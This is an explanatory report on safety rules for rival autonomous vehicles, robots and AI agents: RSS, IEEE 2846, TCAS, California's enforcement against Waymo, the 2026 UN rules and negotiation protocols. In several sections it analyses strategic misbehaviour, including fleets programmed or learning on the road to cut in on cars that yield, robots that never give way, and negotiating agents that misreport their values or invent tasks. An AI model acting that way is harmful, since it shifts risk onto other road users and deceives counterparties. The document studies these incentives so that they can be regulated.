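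In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) plan for cases where a car's assumptions about other vehicles turn out to be false. A complex driving program normally controls the car, and a monitor switches to a simple, safe one whenever the RSS condition is about to fail. The car also has a second rule for when the first rule's assumptions fail. In their main example, the car has to pull over at a chosen spot and assumes that other vehicles will keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car gives up on reaching the spot and only avoids a collision. They proved that this design is safe, though the second rule still assumes a limit on how hard other vehicles brake.

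### Over-caution and cutting in

A gap of 85 metres is nearly twice the German custom, which Intel describes as half the speed in km/h, kept in metres, or 45 metres at 90 km/h. At that speed, a lane of 5-metre cars carries 1,800 cars an hour with 45-metre gaps and about 1,000 with 85-metre gaps. Intel warns that a car will be unable to drive in dense traffic at all if the car ahead is assumed to brake much harder than the car behind is guaranteed to.

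Mobileye's researchers knew that excessive caution would block roads. RSS lets a car change lanes even if others have to adjust to it. The researchers also point out that a driverless car can respond faster and brake more effectively than most people. The last row of the table shows how much faster responses and better braking could help, although harder braking leaves less room for the car behind. Intel also considered dropping the assumption that a car might accelerate while responding, but rejected the idea partly because a car can speed up unintentionally on a slope.

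Other drivers are also more likely to pull into a long gap. Suppose a rival firm's car pulls into the 85-metre gap and leaves 40 metres in front of the careful car. This is a reckless cut-in under RSS, and any crash it causes would be the rival's fault. But the careful car still has to avoid the crash if it can, and then get its gap back. Dropping back 45 metres delays it by 1.8 seconds at this speed. Ten such cut-ins would delay it by 18 seconds, which most passengers would hardly notice. In heavy traffic, though, another car may fill the gap as soon as it opens.

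A firm could therefore program its cars to cut in front of vehicles it knows will yield. RSS can show who was at fault, but somebody has to enforce traffic law against the firm to make cutting in less profitable. The distance rule resembles the warehouse speed limit in that a car gains by following more closely while the others keep their distance.

### When the sensors are wrong

The collision proof assumes that the car has accurate positions and speeds for everything around it. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 25 m/s when it is 20, the car will keep a gap of 85 metres when it needs 99.5.

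Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect each object. If each system fails once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing becomes much more practical because each system only has to meet the lower standard. However, the calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and heavy snow could blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

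### What may a car assume about others?

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 addresses the assumptions directly. The engineering association IEEE based its initial work on RSS, as Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, and Jack Weast of Intel led the group. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast says the group had to give up on perfect safety because it would have limited driverless cars to 5 miles an hour or kept them off the road.

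The standard concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. For each of several common situations, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume a limit. When a car follows another, the model must assume a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. When a car passes a cyclist, the model must assume limits on the cyclist's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. Some of the situations involve rule-breaking, such as a pedestrian crossing against the signal or a vehicle ignoring a red light, so the model cannot assume that everyone obeys the law.

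IEEE's overview shows why setting such limits requires judgement. In the studies it lists, pedestrians walk at about 1.5 m/s on average, but one jaywalker reached 4.6 m/s and the fastest runner reached 12.4 m/s. A car that expected everyone on the pavement to sprint could hardly move through a town.

The standard leaves most of the numbers open. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers have to refine the standard's assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does this for some situations, using limits taken from recorded traffic. IEEE quotes one limit from a German regulation, which allows a driverless car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under that assumption, the car in our example would need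 the 93-metre gap.

IEEE's working group says the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that it also doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe together. They show that cars that are each safe with the same reference car can still crash into one another.

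Suppose all cars drive at 20 m/s with gaps of 30 metres and respond in half a second. The reference car brakes at 6 m/s², firm A's car at 8 and firm B's at 4, so they stop in about 33, 25 and 50 metres once they start braking. A following car also travels 10 metres while responding. The reference car can safely follow A's car, and B's car can safely follow the reference car. But if B's car follows A's, it needs 60 metres to stop and has only 55, made up of the 30-metre gap and the 25 metres A's car travels while braking. Both firms' cars could therefore pass a test against the reference car and still crash into each other. RSS avoids this by setting limits on how hard the car in front may brake and how gently the car behind may brake, and requiring a gap large enough for both limits at once.

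A rule can also fail when others follow a different convention. Li and colleagues simulated warehouse robots with 256 different rules for when to give way. Only 38 of the rules worked when every robot used the same one, and at most five of those worked together. For example, a robot that yields to the left will eventually collide with one that yields to the right, although each is safe among robots that share its rule. The researchers suggest that a regulator publish a set of reference robots, chosen so that any designs that pass a suitable test against them are also safe with each other. Adding robots to the set commits everyone to a more specific convention, which allows more designs to qualify as safe with one another. How to choose a good set is still an open question.

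### Use in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye, which invented RSS, still uses it and lists it among its current technologies. The company's *AV Safety* blog reported in May 2026 that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set conditions. In June, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would start its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027.

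Researchers also use RSS to evaluate other systems. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates test situations that a car could physically get through safely but that its software handles badly. It uses shorter distances than RSS requires, because the RSS distances are too cautious to mark the limit of what is physically possible. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs partly outside the vehicle, where network delays lengthen the response time. In our example, an extra 0.2 seconds adds about 10 metres to the required gap.

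IEEE lists its standard as active, with a 2024 guide to applying it and a 2025 amendment, and the group has no further projects under way. The proof of zero collisions requires competing fleets to follow one rule with the same parameter values, and current practice is far from that. RSS today mostly offers the weaker protection, for one careful car among others that may not follow the same rule.

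### Robots that each do half

Some collision-avoidance systems rely on the other party to help avoid the collision. In reciprocal collision avoidance, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed for robots from 2008 onwards, each robot observes the other's position and velocity. It calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a chosen time, and makes half of that change. The robots don't need to exchange messages, but each assumes the other is following the same method.

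Suppose two round robots, each 1 metre wide, approach head-on from 10 metres apart at 1 m/s each. They will meet in about 5 seconds, and to pass they need to be 1 metre apart sideways. They can do this by each moving aside at 0.1 m/s, in opposite directions. Sharing the move keeps them from swerving repeatedly. If each robot made the whole change itself, both would swerve, detect that the path was clear, turn back and have to swerve again.

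If B's robot goes straight on, A's first adjustment moves it aside by only half a metre, which is not enough. But A's robot keeps recalculating, and each time it makes half of the remaining change. Its sideways speed rises from 0.1 to about 0.15 and then 0.175 m/s, so with enough time and space it makes nearly all of the needed change itself. With too little of either, it may hit B's robot. The method guarantees no collision within the chosen time only if both robots follow it and each can find a velocity that suits all its neighbours. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity, so the robot picks the least bad one.

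This gives B's owner a reason to cheat, since a robot that never moves aside takes the shortest route while A's makes the detour. If A's owner also cheats, the robots crash. In the slow/fast game, a firm did best by speeding whatever its rival did. Here, a firm does best to give way if its rival's robot never will, so a firm gains if it can convince the other that its own robot won't move aside.

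### Aircraft that may not cooperate

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft carry, also works best when both aircraft use it. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and tracks them from the automatic replies of their transponders. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS first issues a warning to the pilots and then an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the version of TCAS that gives these instructions, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one instructs its pilots to climb and the other to descend.

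TCAS can also help against an aircraft that doesn't coordinate. If the other aircraft has no TCAS but its transponder reports its altitude, the equipped aircraft chooses by itself whether to climb or descend. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, TCAS can warn the pilots but can't tell them which way to go. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

| System | Both sides follow it | The other side does not | The other side is undetected |
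|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | No collision | The car won't hit a vehicle ahead that stays within the assumed limits, but others can hit it | Protection depends on assumptions about hidden vehicles |
| Reciprocal avoidance | No collision within the chosen time, if there is room | The robot may make up the difference, without a guarantee | None |
| TCAS | Opposite instructions to the two crews | One-sided instructions if the other aircraft reports its altitude | None |

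Even two aircraft equipped with TCAS are safe only if both crews follow its instructions. In July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the airliner's crew to descend. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

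The cargo crew flew into the other aircraft's path because they correctly followed a procedure that the other crew had not. International rules later stated more clearly that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller. Engineers also made the system better at detecting when two aircraft are moving the same way and at reversing one of the instructions, so that it relies less on the other crew's obedience.

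## Who enforces traffic law when the driver is a company's software?

A safe-distance formula can show that a rival's car cut in recklessly, but on public roads it is governments' job to stop the rival. Competing robotaxi companies drive under traffic law that legislatures wrote for human drivers, not a code the companies negotiated with one another. A company that rejects the law has no other road network to use, so the rules can bind it whether or not it agrees with them.

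California shows how this works in practice. The California DMV, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes its rules as the most comprehensive in the United States. The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The four jobs of writing, detecting, enforcing and answering fall roughly as follows:

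| Job | Who does it on California's roads |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The legislature writes traffic law, the DMV sets the conditions for permits, and emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident |
| Detecting violations | Police officers, helped by the companies' own reports of crashes, system failures and hard braking |
| Enforcing the rules | The DMV, mainly by restricting, suspending or revoking permits |
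| Answering for failures | The manufacturer, which must show that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause |

The manufacturer here is the company behind the driving technology, such as Waymo.

This system does not need rivals to report one another. A police officer gains nothing when a robotaxi company loses business, so the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt saw among competing agents are much less of a worry. But officers miss most of what happens on a road, and the companies' reports may not cover what they miss. If firm A's car cuts in and firm B's car has to brake hard, the hard braking goes into B's report, though A's car caused it.

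### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving within the conditions they are designed for. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes manufacturers' main duties under the rules. A manufacturer must produce a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and handling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, promptly report critical events such as collisions, and send the authorities safety data every year.

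According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that it complies with traffic rules. Their evidence covers every car that runs the same software, whereas a human driving test lasts less than an hour and covers one person.

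The rules also assume that the software will not learn while driving in ways that change its behaviour. Otherwise, a fleet could pass its tests and then learn on the road that other cars yield when it cuts in. A manufacturer can still update the software, but it needs a controlled process for doing so.

The rules set no fixed performance figures, so each manufacturer can defend its own assumptions about other cars' braking in its safety case. Two approved cars may therefore be unsafe together, like the ones Li and colleagues described.

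### Who has to follow them, and when

The UN forum adopted the rules in two legal forms, because the major car markets belong to different treaties:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of who belongs | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binding | A common technical standard, which each country must turn into its own law |
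| Who checks a vehicle before sale | A government authority | In Canada, the manufacturer itself |

Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one can sell it in the others. This avoids a lot of duplicated testing, but it could also let a lenient authority in one country put unsafe cars on another's roads.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. In August, Sandhu and colleagues still expected the global technical regulation to take effect "shortly", and most implementation to follow in 2027. They also expected the EU to require cars that can drive themselves, including those that need a human ready to take over, to comply with Regulation No. 185 before they can be sold.

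Countries that support the rules may still use them differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the American representative at a January drafting session planned to put the text out for public comment, while China's described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. In Canada, the federal transport department has to write the rules into its vehicle safety standards, and provinces and territories have to handle licensing, insurance, liability and traffic law. The UN rules do not bind a robotaxi in San Francisco until the United States writes them into its own regulations.

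### A traffic ticket without a fine

Until July 2026, police in California could ticket a driverless car for parking but not for a moving violation, because state traffic law applied only to human "drivers", according to AutoSpies. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

A state law called AB 1777 closed this gap from 1 July 2026 by creating the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

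1. A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration and insurance papers, gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene, or sends it to the company's address.
3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer asked for a priority review because the driving looked dangerous.
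4. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV's procedure attaches no fine to these notices, although the news media have called them tickets. The violations can, however, count against the company's permit. The DMV told the television station KTVU that repeated or severe noncompliance can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of the permit (*Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*).

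The company accused of a violation has to pass the accusation on to the DMV itself, which is a little odd. A company that hides a notice risks its permit, but only if the DMV learns of the notice another way, presumably from the police. It would be safer for the police to send the DMV a copy directly. The DMV could then check whether the company reported the notice by its deadline, instead of relying mainly on the company to learn of it.

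### Clearing an emergency scene

Other parts of the new system deal with situations where a penalty would come too late. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic geofencing message that marks off an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid that area.

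The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the cars may need longer to leave the area. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels a mile in two minutes, so one that starts a mile away could reach the fire before its company has to tell it to turn around. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department adjusted its definition of the area to be avoided after some commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. The final wording requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the emergency official specifies.

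A geofence is a kind of gate, but each company operates the one for its own cars. If a car enters the prohibited area anyway, the DMV can sanction the company by restricting or suspending its permit.

This arrangement also avoids some problems of a shared coordinator. An emergency official can send the same instruction to competing fleets without knowing where their passengers are going or what they paid. The companies don't have to agree on who gives way, because all their cars have to leave.

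### Why California took Waymo off its freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering public rides on freeways in late 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into lanes closed for construction. Federal regulators found that the software did not recognise highway construction zones, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

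Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled the software in June. In its recall report, Waymo described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed the rides in late July after a software update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers removed debris from a crash. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

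On 11 November, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing, barring the company from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it can return to freeways. The order did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

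The same day, Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The DMV's order became public on 17 November. Three days later, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) still described the freeway service as paused, and the DMV had set no date for a decision.

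Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has pointed to its safety record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, the ban could cause some injuries by sending passengers to human drivers. But an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence about one recurring fault, and most of that driving was probably on ordinary streets, where the service continues. A ban limited to freeways seems a reasonable response to a fault that kept recurring there.

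Conflicting interests do not explain these incidents very well. Waymo had little to gain from driving into a construction zone and was not competing with the workers there. But competition could affect how long a company keeps a faulty service running while it looks for a fix.

### What a permit adds to a fine

A modest fine may matter little to a large fleet. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 per ticket, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The rate rose from 11 tickets a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. Waymo's service also grew, so the rise doesn't prove that the fines had no effect. But a company could easily treat such fines as a cost of picking up passengers.

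Larger fines would have more effect, but the right amount is hard to calculate. Suppose that freeway rides earn a company $100,000 a day in profit, that repairing a fault takes 60 days, and that police will notice 12 violations in that time. The company would earn $6 million by staying on the freeway during the repairs. To make it stop, each fine would have to exceed $500,000, more than 4,000 times the average parking ticket. If police noticed only 6 violations, the fine would have to be twice as large.

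With a permit, the DMV can take the cars off the freeway without estimating any of these numbers, and the company loses its freeway income until it can show that the repair works. The burden of proof also shifts to the company. An authority generally has to prove each violation to impose a fine, but Waymo now has to convince the DMV that its cars are safe enough to return.

A permit also suits the way driverless cars fail. When a Waymo car ignores a closure sign, the fault may be in every car with the same software, rather than in one driver, and a single order can cover all of them. The DMV can fit the restriction to the fault by limiting the size of a fleet, where it drives, how fast, and in what weather. Milder restrictions are also easier to use, because a regulator that could only shut down the whole service might hesitate to act over a problem with road cones.

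Permit requirements can uncover some faults that the police can't see. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case that covers cybersecurity and the safety of the AI, among other things, and the DMV can consult outside experts about it. The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared. For the warehouse robot with worn brakes, the equivalent would be a landlord asking for its service records before letting it in.

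The threat of losing a permit is credible. According to a background document from the California State Assembly, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, lost both its commercial permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The document lists Waymo as the only company with a commercial permit at the time. A regulator may find it harder to ban the only operator than one of several, since passengers would have no other robotaxi to switch to.

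But a permit system depends on how well the regulator judges the evidence. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after construction-zone incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had made corrections. The problem recurred just over three months after its cars returned to the freeways. The DMV could let Waymo return too early again if it relies on a demonstration with too few of the odd layouts found at real roadworks.

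Fines are still useful when a violation is easy to measure and too small to justify a ban. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported on a new rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles are in the way for more than 30 minutes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how a self-driving car behaves, and largely protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives. The authorities can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. They could fine a company for a series of illegal U-turns, whereas a Californian notice would only add to the company's record.

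### What roads have that online settings often lack

Much of this enforcement relies on features of roads that have little to do with AI:

| Feature | On the road | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A robotaxi company needs a permit before it can carry the public | Many agents can start work without anyone's approval |
| Visibility | Police and bystanders can see a car run a red light, and film it | Often only the platform can see what an agent did |
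| Known operator | The police have an address for the company behind the car | An agent's principal may be unknown |
| Physical place | An officer can block the car, and a truck can tow it away | An agent can run on a computer in another country |

Visibility helped in the Waymo case, where a video of the car on Interstate 280 spread widely before the DMV's order became public. Bystanders cannot film two online sellers' agents raising prices together. Even on a road, a video shows only what a car did. Investigators need the company's data to find out why, so the UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant records.

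A robotaxi company would also struggle to escape a ban by starting again under another name. In California, a new company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer commercial rides. This resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers on the internet. The mileage alone is a small obstacle, since 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish each stage in 10 days. But the new company would also need the cars, a safety case and the DMV's approval, while a banned online agent may need only a new account.

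An online marketplace that verifies its sellers, records every action and can close an account has most of the DMV's means of enforcement, though it may also compete with the sellers it polices. Enforcement is much harder on the open internet. Waymo chose to take its cars off the freeways in Phoenix, but if it had refused, Arizona officials would at least have known which company to call and where to find its cars. By contrast, an agent that visits a Californian clinic's booking page may run on a server abroad for a principal in a third country, and the clinic may be the only party able to keep it out.

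## What can negotiation protocols guarantee between agents of rival parties?

When no authority has power over both firms, their agents can still try to settle a conflict by agreement. A negotiation protocol is a set of rules that specifies who may make an offer and when, what kinds of deals the agents can make, and when a deal becomes binding. An agent's strategy is how it chooses among the permitted moves, and its principal decides what that strategy is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, compare a protocol to the rules of chess and a strategy to the way a player decides on the next move.

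Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagined representatives of rival companies meeting to choose a protocol before anyone built the agents. The representatives would want to know whether the protocol wastes value, whether one company might do very badly under it, and whether a dishonest agent could profit. Unlike Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws, which worked only if every programmer obeyed them, these protocols were meant to be rules that each company would follow out of self-interest. But the protocols only help agents reach a deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that someone outside could enforce it once the agents had publicly agreed to it.

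### Offers that can only improve

Their monotonic concession protocol has become a textbook example. In the version that Endriss (2006) describes in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, it works as follows:

1. Both agents make an offer at the same time.
2. In each later round, an agent either repeats its offer or replaces it with one that is better for the other side.
3. If an offer gives the other agent at least as much as that agent is asking for, they have a deal. If both offers do, a coin toss decides between them.
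4. If both agents repeat their offers in the same round, the talks fail and each gets the conflict outcome, which counts as 0.

The talks always end, because there are only so many possible deals and an agent can't take back a concession.

Suppose firms A and B are dividing up the morning's slots at the loading dock, and only four divisions are practical:

| Deal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Product |
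|---|---|---|---|
| A's opening offer | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Compromise that favours A | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Compromise that favours B | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| B's opening offer | 6 | 9 | 54 |

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. He measured this willingness as the share of its own offer that an agent would lose by accepting the other's:

(value of own offer − value of the other's offer) ÷ value of own offer.

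A would lose 4 out of 10 (0.4) by accepting B's offer, and B would lose 5 out of 9 (0.56) by accepting A's. A's figure is lower, so A concedes. This makes sense because A is sure of getting 6 if it accepts, so it should hold out for 10 only if it thinks the chance that B will refuse is below 40%.

Under Zeuthen's rule, A must concede enough that B has to concede next. If A offers the compromise worth 8 to itself and 7 to B, A's figure falls to 0.25 and B's to 0.22, so B moves to the other compromise. Each firm would now lose 1 out of 8 by accepting the other's offer, so their figures are equal and both concede. They swap offers and a coin toss picks one, which gives each firm 7.5 on average. The rule always leads to a deal with the highest product of the two values, because the agent whose offer has the lower product concedes.

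The last round is a weak point. If B concedes and A doesn't, A gets 8 for certain instead of an average of 7.5. B has the same incentive to hold out, and if both do, they get nothing. Endriss notes that agents can make their strategies an equilibrium by choosing at random whether to concede in this round, though the talks will then occasionally break down. In our example, each firm would hold out one time in 15, and the talks would fail about once in 225.

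A simpler protocol avoids the problem by letting each agent make a single offer and adopting the one with the higher product. A firm then does best by offering its favourite among the deals with the highest product. A and B would each propose the compromise it prefers, and a coin toss would decide between the two offers in one round.

Neither protocol can leave a firm worse off than a breakdown would, because both exclude such offers from the start. What a firm would get from a breakdown therefore strongly affects the outcome. Suppose B could earn 5 at another warehouse if the talks failed. Its gains from the last three deals in the table shrink to 2, 3 and 4, and the products become 16, 21 and 24. B now gets the deal it asked for in its opening offer.

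This gives B a reason to invent another warehouse. Both protocols assume that each agent knows what every deal is worth to the other, but competing firms would normally keep this information secret.

### Three or more firms

A concession between two agents is an offer that is better for the other side, but with three agents, an offer could be better for one rival and worse for another. Endriss compared seven definitions of a concession to a group, such as an offer that is better for every other agent or one that raises the others' total. Six of them guarantee that the talks end. The exception requires an improvement for only one of the others, so an agent could alternate forever between an offer that one rival likes and an offer that another likes.

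Deals between pairs cannot always settle everything either. Suppose three firms sit around a table. Each holds its second-choice slot, the firm on its left holds its favourite, and the firm on its right holds its least favourite. Any swap between two firms would leave one with its least favourite slot, so no pair can agree. All three would get their favourites if each passed its slot to the right, but that requires a three-party deal.

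### What hidden values rule out

Zlotkin and Rosenschein found some settings in which no lie benefits an agent, and others in which it can gain by inventing a task that it doesn't need done. For a simple sale, economists have a more general result. Suppose A holds the only early dock slot and B wants to buy it. The slot is worth between 0 and 100 to each firm, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows only its own value. A good protocol would have four properties:

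- B gets the slot whenever it values it more than A does.
- Neither firm expects to lose by taking part.
- Reporting its true value is each firm's best choice if the other does the same.
- Nobody else has to contribute money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no protocol can have all four properties. More rounds or cleverer rules don't help, because a broker who asked the firms for their values could do for them whatever they would do in equilibrium under any protocol. A proof about honest reports to a broker therefore covers every kind of bargaining.

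The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from the charging line needs an outside subsidy. If the slot is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, the mechanism makes honesty the best strategy by charging B only 40 and paying A 60. Each firm then gains 20, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so a sponsor has to supply the other 20. Averaged over all possible values, the smallest subsidy that would work is 16.7, which equals the average gain from trade.

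Without a subsidy, the best protocol for this example moves the slot only if B values it at least 25 more than A. One simple procedure that achieves this has both firms name a price at the same time and trade at the average if B's price is higher than A's. In equilibrium, A asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and B offers two thirds of its value plus 8.3. If A values the slot at 40 and B values it at 60, A asks for 51.7 and B offers 48.3, so they don't trade even though the slot is worth 20 more to B.

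By this calculation, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these have the least at stake, so the firms lose only 16% of the possible gain. In an even simpler protocol, the landlord sets a price of 50 and each firm says yes or no. Neither firm has any reason to lie, and they still get 75% of the possible gain. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, the two can still get at least half of the possible gain despite hidden information.

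The theorem applies only when the two ranges of values overlap and every value within them is possible. For example, if the slot can be worth only 1 or 4 to A and only 0 or 3 to B, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

A missed sale also isn't a safety problem by itself, since nobody is injured when a slot stays with the wrong firm. But if two robots bargain over which enters the aisle first, and both drive in when the talks fail, hidden values will cause some collisions. The landlord can prevent these by choosing a safe conflict outcome, such as both robots waiting outside. Failed talks will then delay the firms without endangering pedestrians.

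Language models may bargain worse than the theory predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes a test of this in supply chains that compares agents with the equilibrium for firms that have private information. It distinguishes agents that give value away to the other side from agents that destroy value by delaying or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. A firm might use the same agent with hundreds of suppliers it could never negotiate with individually, so a systematic error would recur in every contract.

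### Handing the robots to a mediator

A mediator can help when two firms would both gain from a safer outcome but neither will act first. Monderer and Tennenholtz defined a mediator as a reliable party that acts for any agents that ask it to and has no power over the others. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises the formal version, in which the mediator has a plan for every group of agents that might join.

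The mediator in the slow/fast game, which goes slow if both firms hand over their robots and fast if only one does, gives A these payoffs:

| A's choice | B hands over its robot | B goes slow itself | B goes fast itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand over the robot** | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Go slow itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Go fast itself** | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Handing over the robot is at least as good for A as either alternative in every column, and better than both in the first. A therefore risks nothing by joining, whatever B does. The same is true of B, and if both join, each gets 3. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, has a mediator that achieves the highest possible total payoff in equilibrium.

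Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by trial and error alongside the agents, for games where nobody knows the best plan in advance. When they trained a mediator only to raise the agents' total payoff, some agents refused to join, because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit the agents that had joined. Constraints that made joining worthwhile for each agent solved this. A mediator could also achieve more when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

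This arrangement may be bad for the pedestrian in the aisle, because the mediator deliberately breaks the speed limit if only one firm joins. If it drove that firm's robot slowly, the other firm could get 4 by staying out and speeding. A landlord could use a safer threat, such as closing the aisle to any firm that doesn't join. But a landlord who controls access to the aisle could simply impose the speed limit.

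The firms also have to trust the mediator to follow its plans, even if a rival offers it money to do otherwise. They need to know that nobody can tamper with its software and that it correctly identifies who has joined. In the theory, an agent can't join and then act for itself, but in a real warehouse somebody would have to disconnect the owner's remote control to prevent this.

In two of the four games tested by Tewolde and colleagues, handing over control to a mediator was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the agents' own mediator designs. The figure was about 22% lower in the other two, mostly because of designs by weaker models. The weaker models also often failed to use a good mediator. On the study's 0–100% cooperation scale, payoffs averaged 87% for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and 24% for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing over control as its best choice but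 still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### What current agent protocols check

Companies have released several protocols for AI agents since 2024, but most of these do something more basic than the protocols above. Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out that network engineers use the word "protocol" for the structure of the messages that computers exchange, while they themselves meant the rules for reaching agreement. The new standards are mainly protocols in the engineers' sense. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe these among others:

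| Protocol | Who developed it | What it handles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | Communication between an agent and its tools | Whether the agent is using a tool for a harmful purpose |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Communication between agents | Whether the messages are true, and what the agents agree to |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal | Payments that agents make, using signed "mandates" | Whether the purchase harms anyone else |

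A mandate is a record of what an agent has permission to pay for. Its cryptographic signature lets a merchant check who gave the permission and whether anyone has altered the record. Without this check, a merchant dealing with a stranger's agent can find it hard to tell whether the agent has permission to buy something.

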